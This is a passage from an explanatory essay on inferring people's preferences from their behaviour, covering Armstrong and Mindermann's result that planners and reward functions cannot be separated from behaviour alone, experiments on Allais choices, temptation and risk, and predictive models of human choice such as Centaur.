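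This makes the conjecture plausible, and the NeurIPS reviewer found the explanation convincing after reading the authors' reply. But picking one division out of a thousand takes only 10 bits, so the conjecture requires many such choices. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to divide behaviour into aims and errors. This is weaker evidence, since a short program can be very hard to find.

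If the conjecture is true, simplicity favours the degenerate pairs over the reasonable ones. Even if it is false, some reasonable pair is only about as simple as the degenerate ones, so simplicity still doesn't single it out.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. We could penalise programs that take a long time to run. This seems to count against the greedy pair, which has to run the policy once for every available action, but the indifferent pair runs as fast as the policy itself. We could measure the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function, but each degenerate pair makes one of the two trivial. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could still meet this requirement by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in others.

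One objection is that the degenerate pairs may hide the agent's aims without removing them. The shortest program for a chess player's moves probably includes something like a search for checkmate. If we turn that program into an indifferent pair, the search is still there, in the planner. This is a good reason to look at how the program works. But we can't conclude from simplicity alone that checkmate is the player's aim, because the program is equally short whichever part of it we call the reward function.

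### The assumptions people share

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn by observing behaviour. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann think a few such assumptions might let an observer learn the rest from data. For instance, Evans and colleagues allow only a limited list of errors, which rules out all three degenerate planners.

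Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison may be too strong, because what a worker wants could be an ordinary fact about him that his behaviour doesn't settle. For example, the assumption that people dislike pain seems to be a factual claim about people. The theorem shows that behaviour can't confirm it, but there may be other evidence.

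Asking the worker what he prefers doesn't settle the question, because his policy already includes what he would say in answer to any question. His answers are therefore more behaviour to be explained. In the indifferent pair, his planner makes him say "I'd prefer the apple" whatever he wants. To learn anything from his answer, we have to assume that people usually report their wishes correctly. This assumption is sensible and would exclude a great many pairs, but we still wouldn't know which answers to trust when they conflict, and people's answers about their own values can depend on the order of the questions.

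We could also assume that agents are competent. Kosoy's measure does this by requiring an agent to do better than chance at getting what it wants. The anti-greedy worker never gets what he wants, so he fails this test. But judged on this one choice, the tempted worker also fails, and his reversed partner passes. The greedy worker always passes, so an observer who looks only for the most competent agent will choose him and conclude that nobody ever makes a mistake.

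An observer who infers a limited agent's preferences from its behaviour has to allow for some mistakes and decide which they are. A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* shows how widely observers can differ on this. One observer might think that a man who drinks coffee every morning would rather not, but can't wake up without it. Another might think that he wants heroin and that not trying it is a mistake, since he would behave as if he wanted it once he had tried it. Both observers can predict everything the man does, and neither has to regard him as generally incompetent. Most people would reject the second theory immediately, but they would do so because of what they already believe about drugs and human wellbeing.

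The most promising suggestion is to look at how the agent makes its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a woman playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing. If she judged her chances from her cards, she expected to win, so she wanted the money. If she judged them from Bob's confidence, she expected to lose, so she wanted to flatter him.

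If the woman were a computer program, we could read the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. The code gives us evidence that the bet doesn't, but we can use it only if we know which quantity in the program represents her chance of winning. A programmer may have labelled that quantity, though the label could be misleading, and a brain has no such labels.

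### One mechanism, two sets of preferences

Aronowitz argues that an observer could know every step of the mechanism and still not know which part to call the agent's preferences. The example is again the diner who switches from eggplant to Xi'an noodles when Lanzhou noodles appear on the menu.

In the version adapted from Howes and colleagues, the diner's preferences are a stored ranking that puts the Xi'an noodles above the eggplant. The diner can consult this ranking only through unreliable samples. In the version adapted from Icard, the preferences are the diner's tendencies to produce those samples.

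The samples, calculations and choices are the same in both versions, but the two descriptions give different verdicts on how rational the diner is.

| Standard of rationality | Preferences are the stored ranking | Preferences are the tendencies |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a dish never reverses the preference between two others | Met | Not met |
| The diner chooses as well as the accessible information allows | Met | Not met |
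| The diner's choices always reflect the diner's preferences | Not met | Met |

Strictly, Aronowitz thinks the first standard may not even apply to tendencies, because they aren't a ranking.

The dispute is about more than words, even though both diners order the same food, because it affects what someone choosing for you should do. Suppose the menu lists only eggplant and Xi'an noodles, and a friend offers to order for you. Your stored ranking puts the noodles first, but you would have picked the eggplant yourself. A friend who knows the ranking should order the noodles if your preferences are that ranking, but would be overruling you if your preferences are your tendencies.

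Aronowitz considers several ways to decide between the descriptions. Decision theory doesn't help, because its standard arguments concern only what an agent does. One of them shows that an agent with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. This argument applies however the agent stores its beliefs. We also can't simply choose the description that makes the diner more rational. There is no obvious way to weigh consistent preferences against choices that match one's preferences, and how rational people are is part of what researchers want to find out.

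Evidence from the brain could help a little. If scientists found a list of dishes in the brain, in order of preference, the stored ranking would be the better description. But they are unlikely to find such a clear list, and failing to find one wouldn't show that there is no ranking, because decision theory doesn't specify what a ranking in a brain should look like.

Simplicity can settle extreme cases. If someone's choices hardly ever vary, it is natural to credit them with a stored ranking. If their choices vary wildly, a ranking that almost never affects what they do explains very little, and tendencies are the better description. Aronowitz thinks people are somewhere in between, and suggests handling this with standards designed for imperfect agents, such as efficiency and partial consistency. These standards would be partly normative, so a detailed study of mechanisms ends up needing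 normative assumptions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's study of policies does.

### A planner that is nearly right

Any practical method has to assume some planner, and the assumption will never be perfect. Some errors do no harm. If a Boltzmann-rational agent has a constant α of 1 and the observer assumes it is 2, the observer will halve all the differences in value but still rank the options correctly. Assuming any other positive constant would give the same ranking.

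A wrong assumption about discounting can reverse the ranking an observer infers. The naive hyperbolic discounter values a Mars bar at 10 when eaten, and an apple at 4 when eaten and 8 the next day. With k = 1, the apple is worth 4 + 8/2 = 8 at the moment of choice, so the discounter takes the Mars bar. Suppose the observer correctly infers these values of 10 and 8, and knows that the apple's immediate value is 4. If the observer assumes a discount rate k′, the apple's later benefit b must satisfy 4 + b/(1 + k′) = 8, so b = 4(1 + k′).

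| Assumed k′ | Inferred later benefit | Apple's total value | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 8 | 12 | Apple |
| 0.5 | 6 | 10 | Neither |
| 0 | 4 | 8 | Mars bar |

In this case the observer can underestimate the worker's impatience by almost half and still get the ranking right. An observer who underestimates it by more than half will conclude that the worker prefers the Mars bar, and further choices from the same tray will not correct the error.

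Skalse and Abate prove that even knowing an agent's planner exactly isn't always enough to determine its reward function from its behaviour. For naive and sophisticated agents that choose by a version of the Boltzmann formula, behaviour determines the reward function only up to a kind of potential shaping adapted to the planner. If an agent discounts hyperbolically, two reward functions related in this way can produce the same behaviour now but different behaviour if the agent becomes more patient.

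Their theorem covers every environment in which an agent has a fixed maximum number of steps and can affect which states it reaches. For any reward function the agent might have and any discount factor γ, there is a rival reward function that leads to exactly the same behaviour from the agent but has a different best policy for an exponential discounter with factor γ. This holds unless γ equals the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the present, which is one half for a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1. A related theorem covers agents that look only a fixed number of steps ahead, but it guarantees this problem only in some environments.

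For example, suppose a second worker has the same planner and k as the worker who switched snacks, but values an apple at 8 when eaten and gets no benefit from it the next day. At the moment of choice, the apple is worth 8 to both workers and the Mars bar is worth 10. A week ahead, the Mars bar is worth 1.25, while the apple is worth 1.39 to the first worker but only 8/8 = 1 to the second. The second worker should therefore ask for a Mars bar.

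But suppose the second worker also gets 0.39 from the act of asking for fruit, perhaps because it makes a good impression. The apple is then worth 1.39 to him in advance as well, so both workers ask for the apple and later take the Mars bar. Before discounting, the apple is worth 12 to the first worker and 8.39 to the second, and the Mars bar is worth 10. If preferences are values before discounting, the first worker prefers the apple and the second prefers the Mars bar.

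An observer could rule out the second worker by assuming that rewards come only from eating. This might be reasonable, but it is an assumption about what the workers want, and the observer needs it even though they already know exactly how the workers plan.

### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

So far the observer has known what the agent believes about the results of its actions. Usually the observer has to infer these beliefs from the same behaviour it uses to infer preferences. Rawat and Rust show how little information this behaviour provides compared with the number of unknowns. For an agent with 3 possible actions in each of 10 states, the observed choice probabilities contain 20 independent numbers. By their count, the observer would have to infer 321 unknown numbers from these to recover the agent's rewards, beliefs and discount rate.

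Economists usually deal with this by assuming that the agent's beliefs are correct (rational expectations). They can then measure the true probabilities and treat them as the agent's beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that even with this assumption, an agent's preferences in a new situation can remain undetermined, even if the observer also knows its ultimate goal.

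In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, and wants as many patients as possible to recover. It knows exactly how well each treatment works in its current hospital, where 40 percent of patients have normal blood pressure. Half of these patients recover with A, and all of them recover with B. Among the other 60 percent, a third recover with either treatment. The system therefore prefers B.

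Now suppose the system has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives everybody normal blood pressure. For the 40 percent who would have had it anyway, the system expects B to do better, and this adds 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B's lead in the overall recovery rate. The system's past behaviour doesn't show what it expects for the other 60 percent, who may differ from the first group in other ways, such as fitness. It might expect B to cure all of them and A none, or the reverse. B's expected lead could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can't tell which treatment the system will prefer.

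Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits are exact, in the sense that every value between them fits some set of beliefs the system might have. They also calculate what happens under weaker assumptions:

| What the observer assumes about the system | B's lowest possible lead | B's highest possible lead |
|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs about the current hospital, known goal | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Beliefs that may be wrong by up to 0.1, known goal | −0.55 | 0.88 |
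| Correct beliefs, and a goal of its own that is met in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | 0.82 |
| Correct beliefs, and a goal that may have nothing to do with recovery | −1 | 1 |

The range would be narrower if normal blood pressure were more common in the current hospital. The system's expectations would then be unknown for fewer patients, and the observer might be able to rule out A. Seeing the system work in several hospitals also helps narrow the range. But if the system learns only that something about its patients will change, and the observer doesn't know how it interprets this, the observer can't rule out any choice. An agent that only roughly maximises its goal is also harder to predict, because it may take the worse option when the difference is small.

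The last row of the table is the closest to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The observer knows everything the system believes about its current hospital, but assumes nothing about how the system's goal relates to observable recoveries. B's lead could then be anything from −1 to 1, the same range as before the observer had watched the system treat any patients.

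## Are inconsistent choices mistakes?

When a person's choices conflict, an observer has to decide whether the conflict is an error. Savage decided that his own answers to Allais's questions contained an error, whereas Allais thought the same pattern of answers was reasonable. If Savage was right, an observer should look past such conflicts to find what people prefer, but doing so discards evidence of their preferences if Allais was right.

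### Disliking temptation

Someone who orders fruit for later and then takes chocolate may have changed their mind or made a mistake. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a third possibility, that the person's preferences stayed the same and included a dislike of being tempted.

Their agent ranks menus as well as the options on them. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = the highest value of u(x) + v(x) on A − the highest value of v(y) on A.

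Here u ranks the options as the agent would if she could commit to one in advance, and v measures how tempting each one is. She picks the option with the highest u + v. If she passes over a more tempting option, the difference in v is her cost of self-control.

Suppose an apple has a u of 3 and a v of 0, and a chocolate bar has a u of 1 and a v that depends on how strong her craving is.

| Snacks on offer | Value if the bar's v is 1.5 | Value if the bar's v is 3 |
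|---|---|---|
| Apple only | 3 | 3 |
| Apple and bar | 1.5 (takes the apple) | 1 (takes the bar) |
| Bar only | 1 | 1 |

With the weaker craving, the apple scores 3 and the bar 2.5, so she takes the apple. But resisting the bar leaves her with only 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and she would rather it had not been on offer. With the stronger craving, the bar scores 4 and she gives in. Resisting would have left her with 3 − 3 = 0, which is worse than the 1 she gets from the bar.

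An ordinary utility maximiser never minds an extra option, because she can ignore it. Gul and Pesendorfer replace this with a weaker condition, set betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. They prove that an agent's ranking of menus satisfies this condition, along with the usual axioms of expected utility, exactly when some u and v represent it. Some people would violate this condition. If each extra temptation wears a person down, a tray with an apple, a bar and crisps could be worse for her than a tray with the apple and either one of the others.

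If the agent always gives in, Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts the same behaviour as an older one by Robert Strotz, in which preferences change over time and the earlier self tries to outwit the later one. Her choices then can't show whether she has one set of preferences or two. But the models differ on whether removing the bar helps her. In Strotz's model the later self loses something she wanted, while in Gul and Pesendorfer's the agent is simply better off.

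The models differ when she can resist the bar. In Strotz's model, she has no reason to remove the bar if she would take the apple anyway, so paying to remove it would be evidence that temptation itself bothers her. The snack experiment doesn't provide this evidence because nobody offered the Amsterdam workers a choice of trays.

The model is a good reason not to treat every switch from fruit to chocolate as an error. Defenders of the hidden-aims view tend to do so, and they could still say that u gives the agent's real preferences and v is a distortion. But she feels the effort of resisting, so anyone choosing a tray for her should take it into account. Those who think people hold several rankings can easily accept the model, since u and v are two rankings that the agent adds together.

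### Arguing with people about Allais

Temptation doesn't explain the Allais choices, because nothing in them is more tempting at one time than another. One way to find out whether they are mistakes is to explain independence, the axiom they violate, and see whether people change their answers. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried this in 1974 with 29 people. Those who had violated the axiom read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for violating it. When everyone chose again, violating the axiom was still the most common pattern.

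The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical. Almost fifty years later, an experiment at the University of Osnabrück repeated the test with 147 people and real money.

| Before reading the argument | Obeyed the axiom afterwards | Violated it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the axiom (87 people) | 54 | 33 |
| Violated it (60 people) | 32 | 28 |

The number of people who violated the axiom rose only from 60 to 61, but the direction of their violations changed. At first, people violated it in Allais's direction about as often as in the opposite direction, which nobody defends. Afterwards, 50 people chose as Allais recommended and only 11 violated the axiom in the opposite direction.

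The undefended violations look like slips, and 16 people corrected theirs after reading the case for the axiom, as the hidden-aims view predicts. But 31 people who had obeyed the axiom switched to Allais's pattern after reading his case, which is hard to explain if everyone really wants to obey the axiom. Another 16 switched from Allais's pattern to obeying the axiom, so not everyone who chose his pattern had a firm taste for it.

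These results best fit the idea that people construct preferences from whatever considerations are in front of them. On the reflective view, people who would side with whichever argument they read have no preference here, but we can't tell who they are because each participant read only one argument.

### Choosing between a rule and a choice

Nielsen and Rehbeck confronted people with rules they had chosen themselves, without giving them any arguments. Their main experiment involved 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. In the first part, each person saw a series of rules, drawn as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it determine a later choice or to make that choice themselves.

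Six of the rules were standard axioms, including transitivity, independence and dominance (choosing the lottery with the better chance of a good prize, whatever counts as good). The other six were their opposites, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose C over A", included to catch people who would agree to anything. On average, about 85 percent of people adopted each axiom and about 10 percent adopted each opposite.

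The participants then answered 33 questions about lotteries, most of them designed to provoke violations. People who had adopted an axiom broke it about as often as people who had not. Finally, the experimenters showed participants each axiom they had adopted and broken, beside the choices that conflicted with it. Participants could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or do neither.

| Rule in conflict with choices | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
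|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposites | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The results support the view that violations of transitivity are mostly mistakes by people's own standards, but people changed choices that violated independence only about a third of the time.

The conflicts people left alone don't necessarily reflect their tastes. People left nearly half of the dominance violations alone, though hardly anyone wants a worse chance of winning money. Many people probably didn't understand the conflict or were tired of revising. In a version of the experiment where choosing for oneself cost a dollar, people left 33 percent of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 65 percent at the last.

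The view that people use their limited thinking efficiently can account for most of this. Checking 33 answers against six rules takes a lot of work, but a conflict is easy to notice when a screen displays it. A person could therefore care about a rule, break it often and gladly correct the choices that broke it. On Bernheim and Rangel's view, a revised choice doesn't count for more than the original, because the person made it in a particular frame too.

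### Correction or pressure

People might also revise their choices because an experimenter has pointed out a conflict and seems to expect a response. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to avoid this by using neutral wording and letting people resolve a conflict in either direction or not at all. People who had adopted both an axiom and its opposite changed their choices to fit the axiom in 40 percent of conflicts, but to fit the opposite in only 19 percent. If they had just been obeying whatever rule was on the screen, the two figures should have been about the same.

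The evidence is weaker for independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated that part of the experiment online with 500 people. When people's choices conflicted with independence, they changed them to follow it 31 percent of the time, and they revised at the same rate when their choices conflicted with the opposite of independence. The people who adopted the opposite tended to understand the instructions less well, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. Still, if people revise just as readily to follow a rule that makes no sense, revision alone is poor evidence that the original choice was a mistake.

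More reflective people were no more likely to side with the axiom, either. The online participants took a test that rewards people for checking their first intuition. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped the axiom (36 percent against 17), while those with above-average scores did each about equally often (27 percent against 30). This counts against the idea that everyone would accept independence if they thought hard enough, though a short test is a crude measure of reflection.

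In Osnabrück, the argument for the axiom persuaded 53 percent of those who read it and Allais's argument persuaded 36 percent, so people weren't simply doing what they were told. In another experiment there, people who read both arguments were about as likely to switch as people who read only the argument against their own choice. This suggests that the content of the arguments mattered. But an argument can persuade people without revealing what they wanted before they read it.

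One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said the choices that broke the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and ended up switching them all. This person may have had no clear preference between those lotteries and may have been glad of a rule to decide between them. If so, the participant formed a preference where there had been a near tie, rather than correcting a mistake or giving in to pressure.

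A revision would be better evidence of a mistake if the person could say what they had overlooked, and if they later chose differently when nobody was pointing out conflicts. Both experiments took an hour or less, so neither shows whether the revisions lasted.

The same difficulty would arise with snacks. If Read and van Leeuwen had shown workers their order for an apple just as they were reaching for a Mars bar, more of them would probably have taken the apple. Some would have switched because they remembered a plan they cared about, and others because they were embarrassed.

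### Being unsure what is best

Another approach is to ask people how sure they are of their choices. The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber call a person's doubt about which decision is best for them "cognitive uncertainty". In work published in 2023, they found that people with more cognitive uncertainty respond less to changes in the problem, such as a change in the probability of winning.

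Falling back on a middling answer when unsure could make people look as if they had unusual tastes for risk. Suppose an unsure person treats every chance of winning as halfway between its true value and 50 percent, so that 10 percent becomes 30 percent and 90 percent becomes 70 percent. She will pay too much for long shots and too little for near-certainties, even though she has no special liking for the first or dislike of the second. This supports the view that people use limited thinking efficiently, since a middling answer is sensible when a better one is hard to work out. An observer who models errors explicitly could include the same tendency in the planner.

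Enke and colleagues later argued, partly from subjects' low confidence, that hyperbolic discounting is a mistake, at least in experiments with money. If they are right, Evans and colleagues were justified in counting Alice's impatience as a flaw in her planning.

However, people may feel unsure for reasons unrelated to mistakes. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, examined this in experiments with more than 4,000 people. In the main one, 999 people made choices such as $23 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $30, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They took the safer option 78 percent of the time when their confidence was 50 or more, but only 43 percent of the time when it was below 50. If low confidence were a sign of error, this would mean that people take risks by mistake and truly prefer caution.

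In a follow-up, Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 people to rate eight possible reasons why they had been less than fully confident. More than one reason could tie for the top rating. For half of the risky choices, people gave the top rating to the reason that the option they had chosen might turn out badly. They gave it to a reason that implied they might have chosen wrongly, such as not understanding the options or using a shortcut, only 22 percent of the time. This figure rose to 38 percent when the experimenters used Enke and colleagues' question, which is more precisely about the "best decision".

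Low confidence is therefore a poor guide to which choices are mistakes. This is consistent with Enke and Graeber's finding that unsure people respond less to probabilities. Some people also said they were nearly indifferent or saw more than one right way to weigh the options, as we would expect if their preferences were incomplete.

### Risk preferences without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, looked for the familiar patterns of risky choice in decisions without risk, where they could only be mistakes. Participants saw descriptions of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the experimenter opened one box at random and paid what was inside. In the "mirror" version, the experimenter opened all the boxes and paid the average, in this case $22.50 for certain. Anyone who values this mirror at less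 than $22.50 is making a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk.

In the main experiment, 184 people valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors. With lotteries, they overvalued unlikely gains and undervalued likely ones, as people usually do, and did the reverse for losses. This pattern was 97 percent as strong with mirrors. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, was about 80 percent as strong with mirrors. People who showed these patterns more strongly with lotteries tended to do so with mirrors too (the correlation was 0.62). Oprea concluded that much of what economists call risk preference is a systematic mistake people make when something is hard to value.

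If that is right, the finding is a serious problem for anyone who infers risk preferences directly from choices. It supports the view that people have stable aims but limited ability to work out how to achieve them. It also fits the view that people construct valuations on the spot, using rough methods they carry from one task to another.

Critics soon offered a simpler explanation, that many participants had mistaken the mirrors for lotteries. Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu pointed out in 2025 that 75 percent of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Most of those who made no errors valued the mirrors correctly but still showed the usual patterns for lotteries.

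Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that this result depends on using the median. Among participants who made no errors, the mean valuations of mirrors still deviate in the usual direction, and the correlation with lotteries is similarly strong. The questions were also meant to train participants, whose error rates fell as they answered them. Both sides' figures can be right, because if most careful participants value mirrors correctly and a minority err in the same direction, the mean will show an error that the median does not.

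Bernheim and colleagues collected new data on a related question, using choices between two options instead of valuations. They compared how often people took the safer lottery with how often they took its counterpart in a task without risk. Someone who always chose the higher average payment would take the safer lottery half the time.

| Experiment | Lotteries | Tasks without risk |
|---|---|---|
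| Main experiment, choices made without prompting | 76% | 64% |
| Main experiment, payments written out before each choice | 74% | 55% |
| Close to Oprea's design | 78% | 60% |
| Close to Oprea's design, with a reminder that there is no risk | 76% | 53% |
| Close to Oprea's design, only people with no comprehension errors | 81% | 49% |

The apparent caution in riskless tasks nearly disappears when people understand that there is no risk, while caution about lotteries remains. Wu found a similar effect in a 2025 experiment. People who passed the comprehension questions were slightly more cautious about lotteries than people who failed them. This counts against Oprea's suggestion that people who fail are inattentive and take the same shortcuts everywhere, because then those who passed should have been less cautious about lotteries too.

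Bernheim and colleagues found the same for the common ratio effect, which is closely related to the Allais choices. Many people prefer $23 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $30, but prefer a 16 percent chance of $30 to a 20 percent chance of $23. Dividing both probabilities in the first pair by five gives the second, so independence requires anyone who prefers the $23 option in one pair to prefer it in the other. People who made no comprehension errors chose the safer lottery 16 percentage points less often when the probabilities were scaled down like this. The same change made no difference to their choices in the riskless version.

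This is good evidence that the common ratio effect isn't just a result of bad arithmetic, and it makes it more plausible that some violations of independence reflect what people want. It is less decisive about Oprea's patterns, because Bernheim and colleagues didn't ask people to value long shots or losses. In a reply to a post on the blog Data Colada, Oprea adds that prospect theory, the leading account of these patterns, has always been a descriptive theory, and that researchers have long been unsure what it describes.

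Riskless tasks, where every payment is certain, also can't detect mistakes that people make only when they think about risk. For example, someone might turn down the 80 percent chance of $30 because they overestimate how much they would regret ending up with nothing.

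## Does a better prediction of behaviour reveal preferences?

Researchers who disagree about which choices are mistakes can still agree on how well a theory predicts what people will choose next. One might hope that better predictions will also make people's preferences clear.

### The easy goal inference problem

In 2015, Christiano described a problem that tests this hope. Suppose we have a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and a computer with unlimited power, and we want to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem", since a real observer has far less data and computing power, and he thought that even the easy version was wide open.

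An assistant with this table could play chess exactly like the player who overlooks a forced mate, so it would overlook the mate too. To win more games for her, it would have to depart from the table wherever she made a mistake, and the table doesn't show which moves those are. Christiano concludes that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets us imitate that person. We need an account of the person's mistakes to tell us what behaviour to keep and what to discard, and he calls this account "the main affair".

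More data won't settle which account of someone's mistakes is correct, because two accounts can fit the same behaviour equally well, as Armstrong and Mindermann later proved. Christiano doesn't expect anyone to write the correct account by hand either, because he thinks describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is probably no easier than describing all their behaviour. Cognitive science might even show that the question of which account is correct has no clear meaning.

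He makes an exception for narrow domains, where people may behave almost rationally and a simple theory of their errors may be accurate enough. Inferring goals from behaviour can work for driving from one place to another, as Google's recommended routes show. He doubts it can work for designing a city or running a company, where decisions have consequences far beyond any simple domain.

### Predicting people's choices

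Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, and it has. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network on about 13,000 risky-choice problems. Oh and Gobet (2026) write in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* that the network captured patterns that all 21 existing theories had missed. It also learned on its own the S-shaped curve that prospect theory uses for the value of gains and losses. But the network's success doesn't show whether the curve reflects people's tastes or their difficulty in valuing gambles.

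In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) turned 160 psychology experiments into text, covering 60,092 people and about 10.7 million choices. They trained Llama, a language model made by Meta, to predict each choice from the text before it, and called the result Centaur. The table shows the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to people's actual choices.

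| Test | Centaur | Llama before this training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A slot-machine task with a third machine added | 66% | 54% | 38% |

Centaur can also help researchers find explicit theories. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts. Under a simple rule, people count the positive ratings and follow the best expert if there is a tie. Binz and colleagues looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and found that people sometimes followed a better expert against the majority. They then replaced the rule with a weighted average of its two parts, which fitted the choices about as well as Centaur. The new rule describes how people chose, but researchers would still have to decide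 whether a given weight was a considered judgement or a convenient shortcut.

Critics questioned what Centaur had learned. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for four tasks with a command to choose the letter J every time. Centaur should then have predicted J, but it still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models did. Its predictions were worse than with the original instructions, so it made some use of them. But it could predict quite well without the text that explained what people were trying to do.

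Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on the same experiments and found that the models used more than the order of choices. When the researchers replaced the details of what participants saw and of the results of their choices with generic placeholders, the models lost about three-quarters of the information they had learned.

Model size hardly mattered for predicting new people in familiar experiments. One model with less than a hundredth of Centaur's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did as well as Centaur. This suggests that little more of the behaviour in these experiments can be predicted, though the limit might lie in the training method. If the behaviour is the limit, Christiano's situation already exists on a small scale, because predictions are about as good as they can be and there is no agreed way to read preferences from them. Predictions have more room to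 improve in unfamiliar experiments, where only three of the fourteen models beat the best language model without the special training.

### Preferences inside a predictive model

Centaur might have preferences of its own, such as wanting points in the games it plays. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested how Centaur behaves when it plays a game itself instead of predicting someone else's next choice. One of two slot machines paid out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and after 50 rounds the odds swapped. Centaur switched machines less reliably than Llama did, and in some runs it never switched, even though it had been better than Llama at predicting a simulated player's choices in the same game.

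Suppose a person plays the first machine for 55 rounds and then the second for 45. If we always predict that the person will repeat their last choice, we get 98 of the 99 choices after the first right. We miss only the switch, which is the best evidence that the person wanted the payouts. A program that used the same rule to choose its own plays would stay with the first machine forever.

The evidence from other tasks is mixed. Binz and colleagues found that in a different slot-machine game, Centaur playing alone scored about as well as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues used the same kind of game and found that Centaur, unlike people, didn't explore more when it had more rounds left. Someone who attributes preferences by interpretation could say that Centaur wants points only in the games where saying so predicts its behaviour, but that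 preference would be much more fragmented than a person's.

A predictive model might instead contain information about somebody else's preferences. To look for such information, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, collected choices from 591 people who each did several tasks, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another. When it predicted choices about risk and delay from a different kind of task, it gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 49 percent, compared with 45 percent for Centaur and 48 percent for the best ordinary language model. The gains were small, but they depended on using earlier behaviour from the person whose choices were being predicted. The researchers could also detect individual tendencies in the model's internal activity.

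Such a tendency is the closest thing to a preference that anyone has found in these models, because it belongs to one person and helps predict what that person will do in a different situation. But a person can also make the same mistake in different tasks, as Oprea's experiment suggested, so a tendency to avoid gambles could be either a taste or an error.

### Learning the errors from data

If predicting behaviour doesn't explain an agent's mistakes, perhaps a computer could also learn how the agent makes them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated walkers on 14-by-14 grids, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some walkers planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation or misjudged the chance of slipping. Half of the walkers also made random errors.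 The computer had to infer the rewards from the walkers' plans. The researchers then calculated the best behaviour for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the true reward it would collect.

On average across all the walkers, an observer who assumed perfect planning collected 67 percent of the possible reward, and one who assumed Boltzmann-rational planning collected 80 percent. An observer who learned the planner and the rewards together collected 86 percent, but only by starting from a planner trained to be nearly optimal. Another observer, who knew the true rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 examples and so could study the errors separately, collected 90 percent.

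Shah and colleagues also removed the assumption that the walkers were nearly optimal, and tested how well each method predicted their moves after the walls had changed. These are the results for a walker who planned perfectly:

| Observer's method | Moves predicted with new walls | Possible reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Learns planner and rewards with no starting assumption | 72% | 3% |
| Learns both, starting from a nearly optimal planner | 64% | 89% |
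| Assumes Boltzmann-rational planning | 60% | 74% |
| Uses an exact model of good planning | 26% | 98% |

The method with the best predictions of behaviour inferred rewards that were almost useless. They gave good predictions when combined with the planner it had learned, but were no use to a different planner that tried to maximise them. The learned planner had compensated for the wrong rewards, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows is possible.

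The exact model was the worst at predicting the walker's moves but inferred the best rewards. Several moves are often equally good, so an observer can know what a walker wants and still fail to predict which move it will take. But the exact model did well here because it happened to be right about this walker. The same model collected only 9 percent when the walker had no systematic bias but made random errors.

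### Errors that reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an agent's errors can help an observer infer its preferences if the observer models those errors correctly. They used simulations because, with real people, researchers would have to infer the true rewards before they could check their answers. A wrong assumption about people's errors could then bias both the answers and the rewards used to check them.

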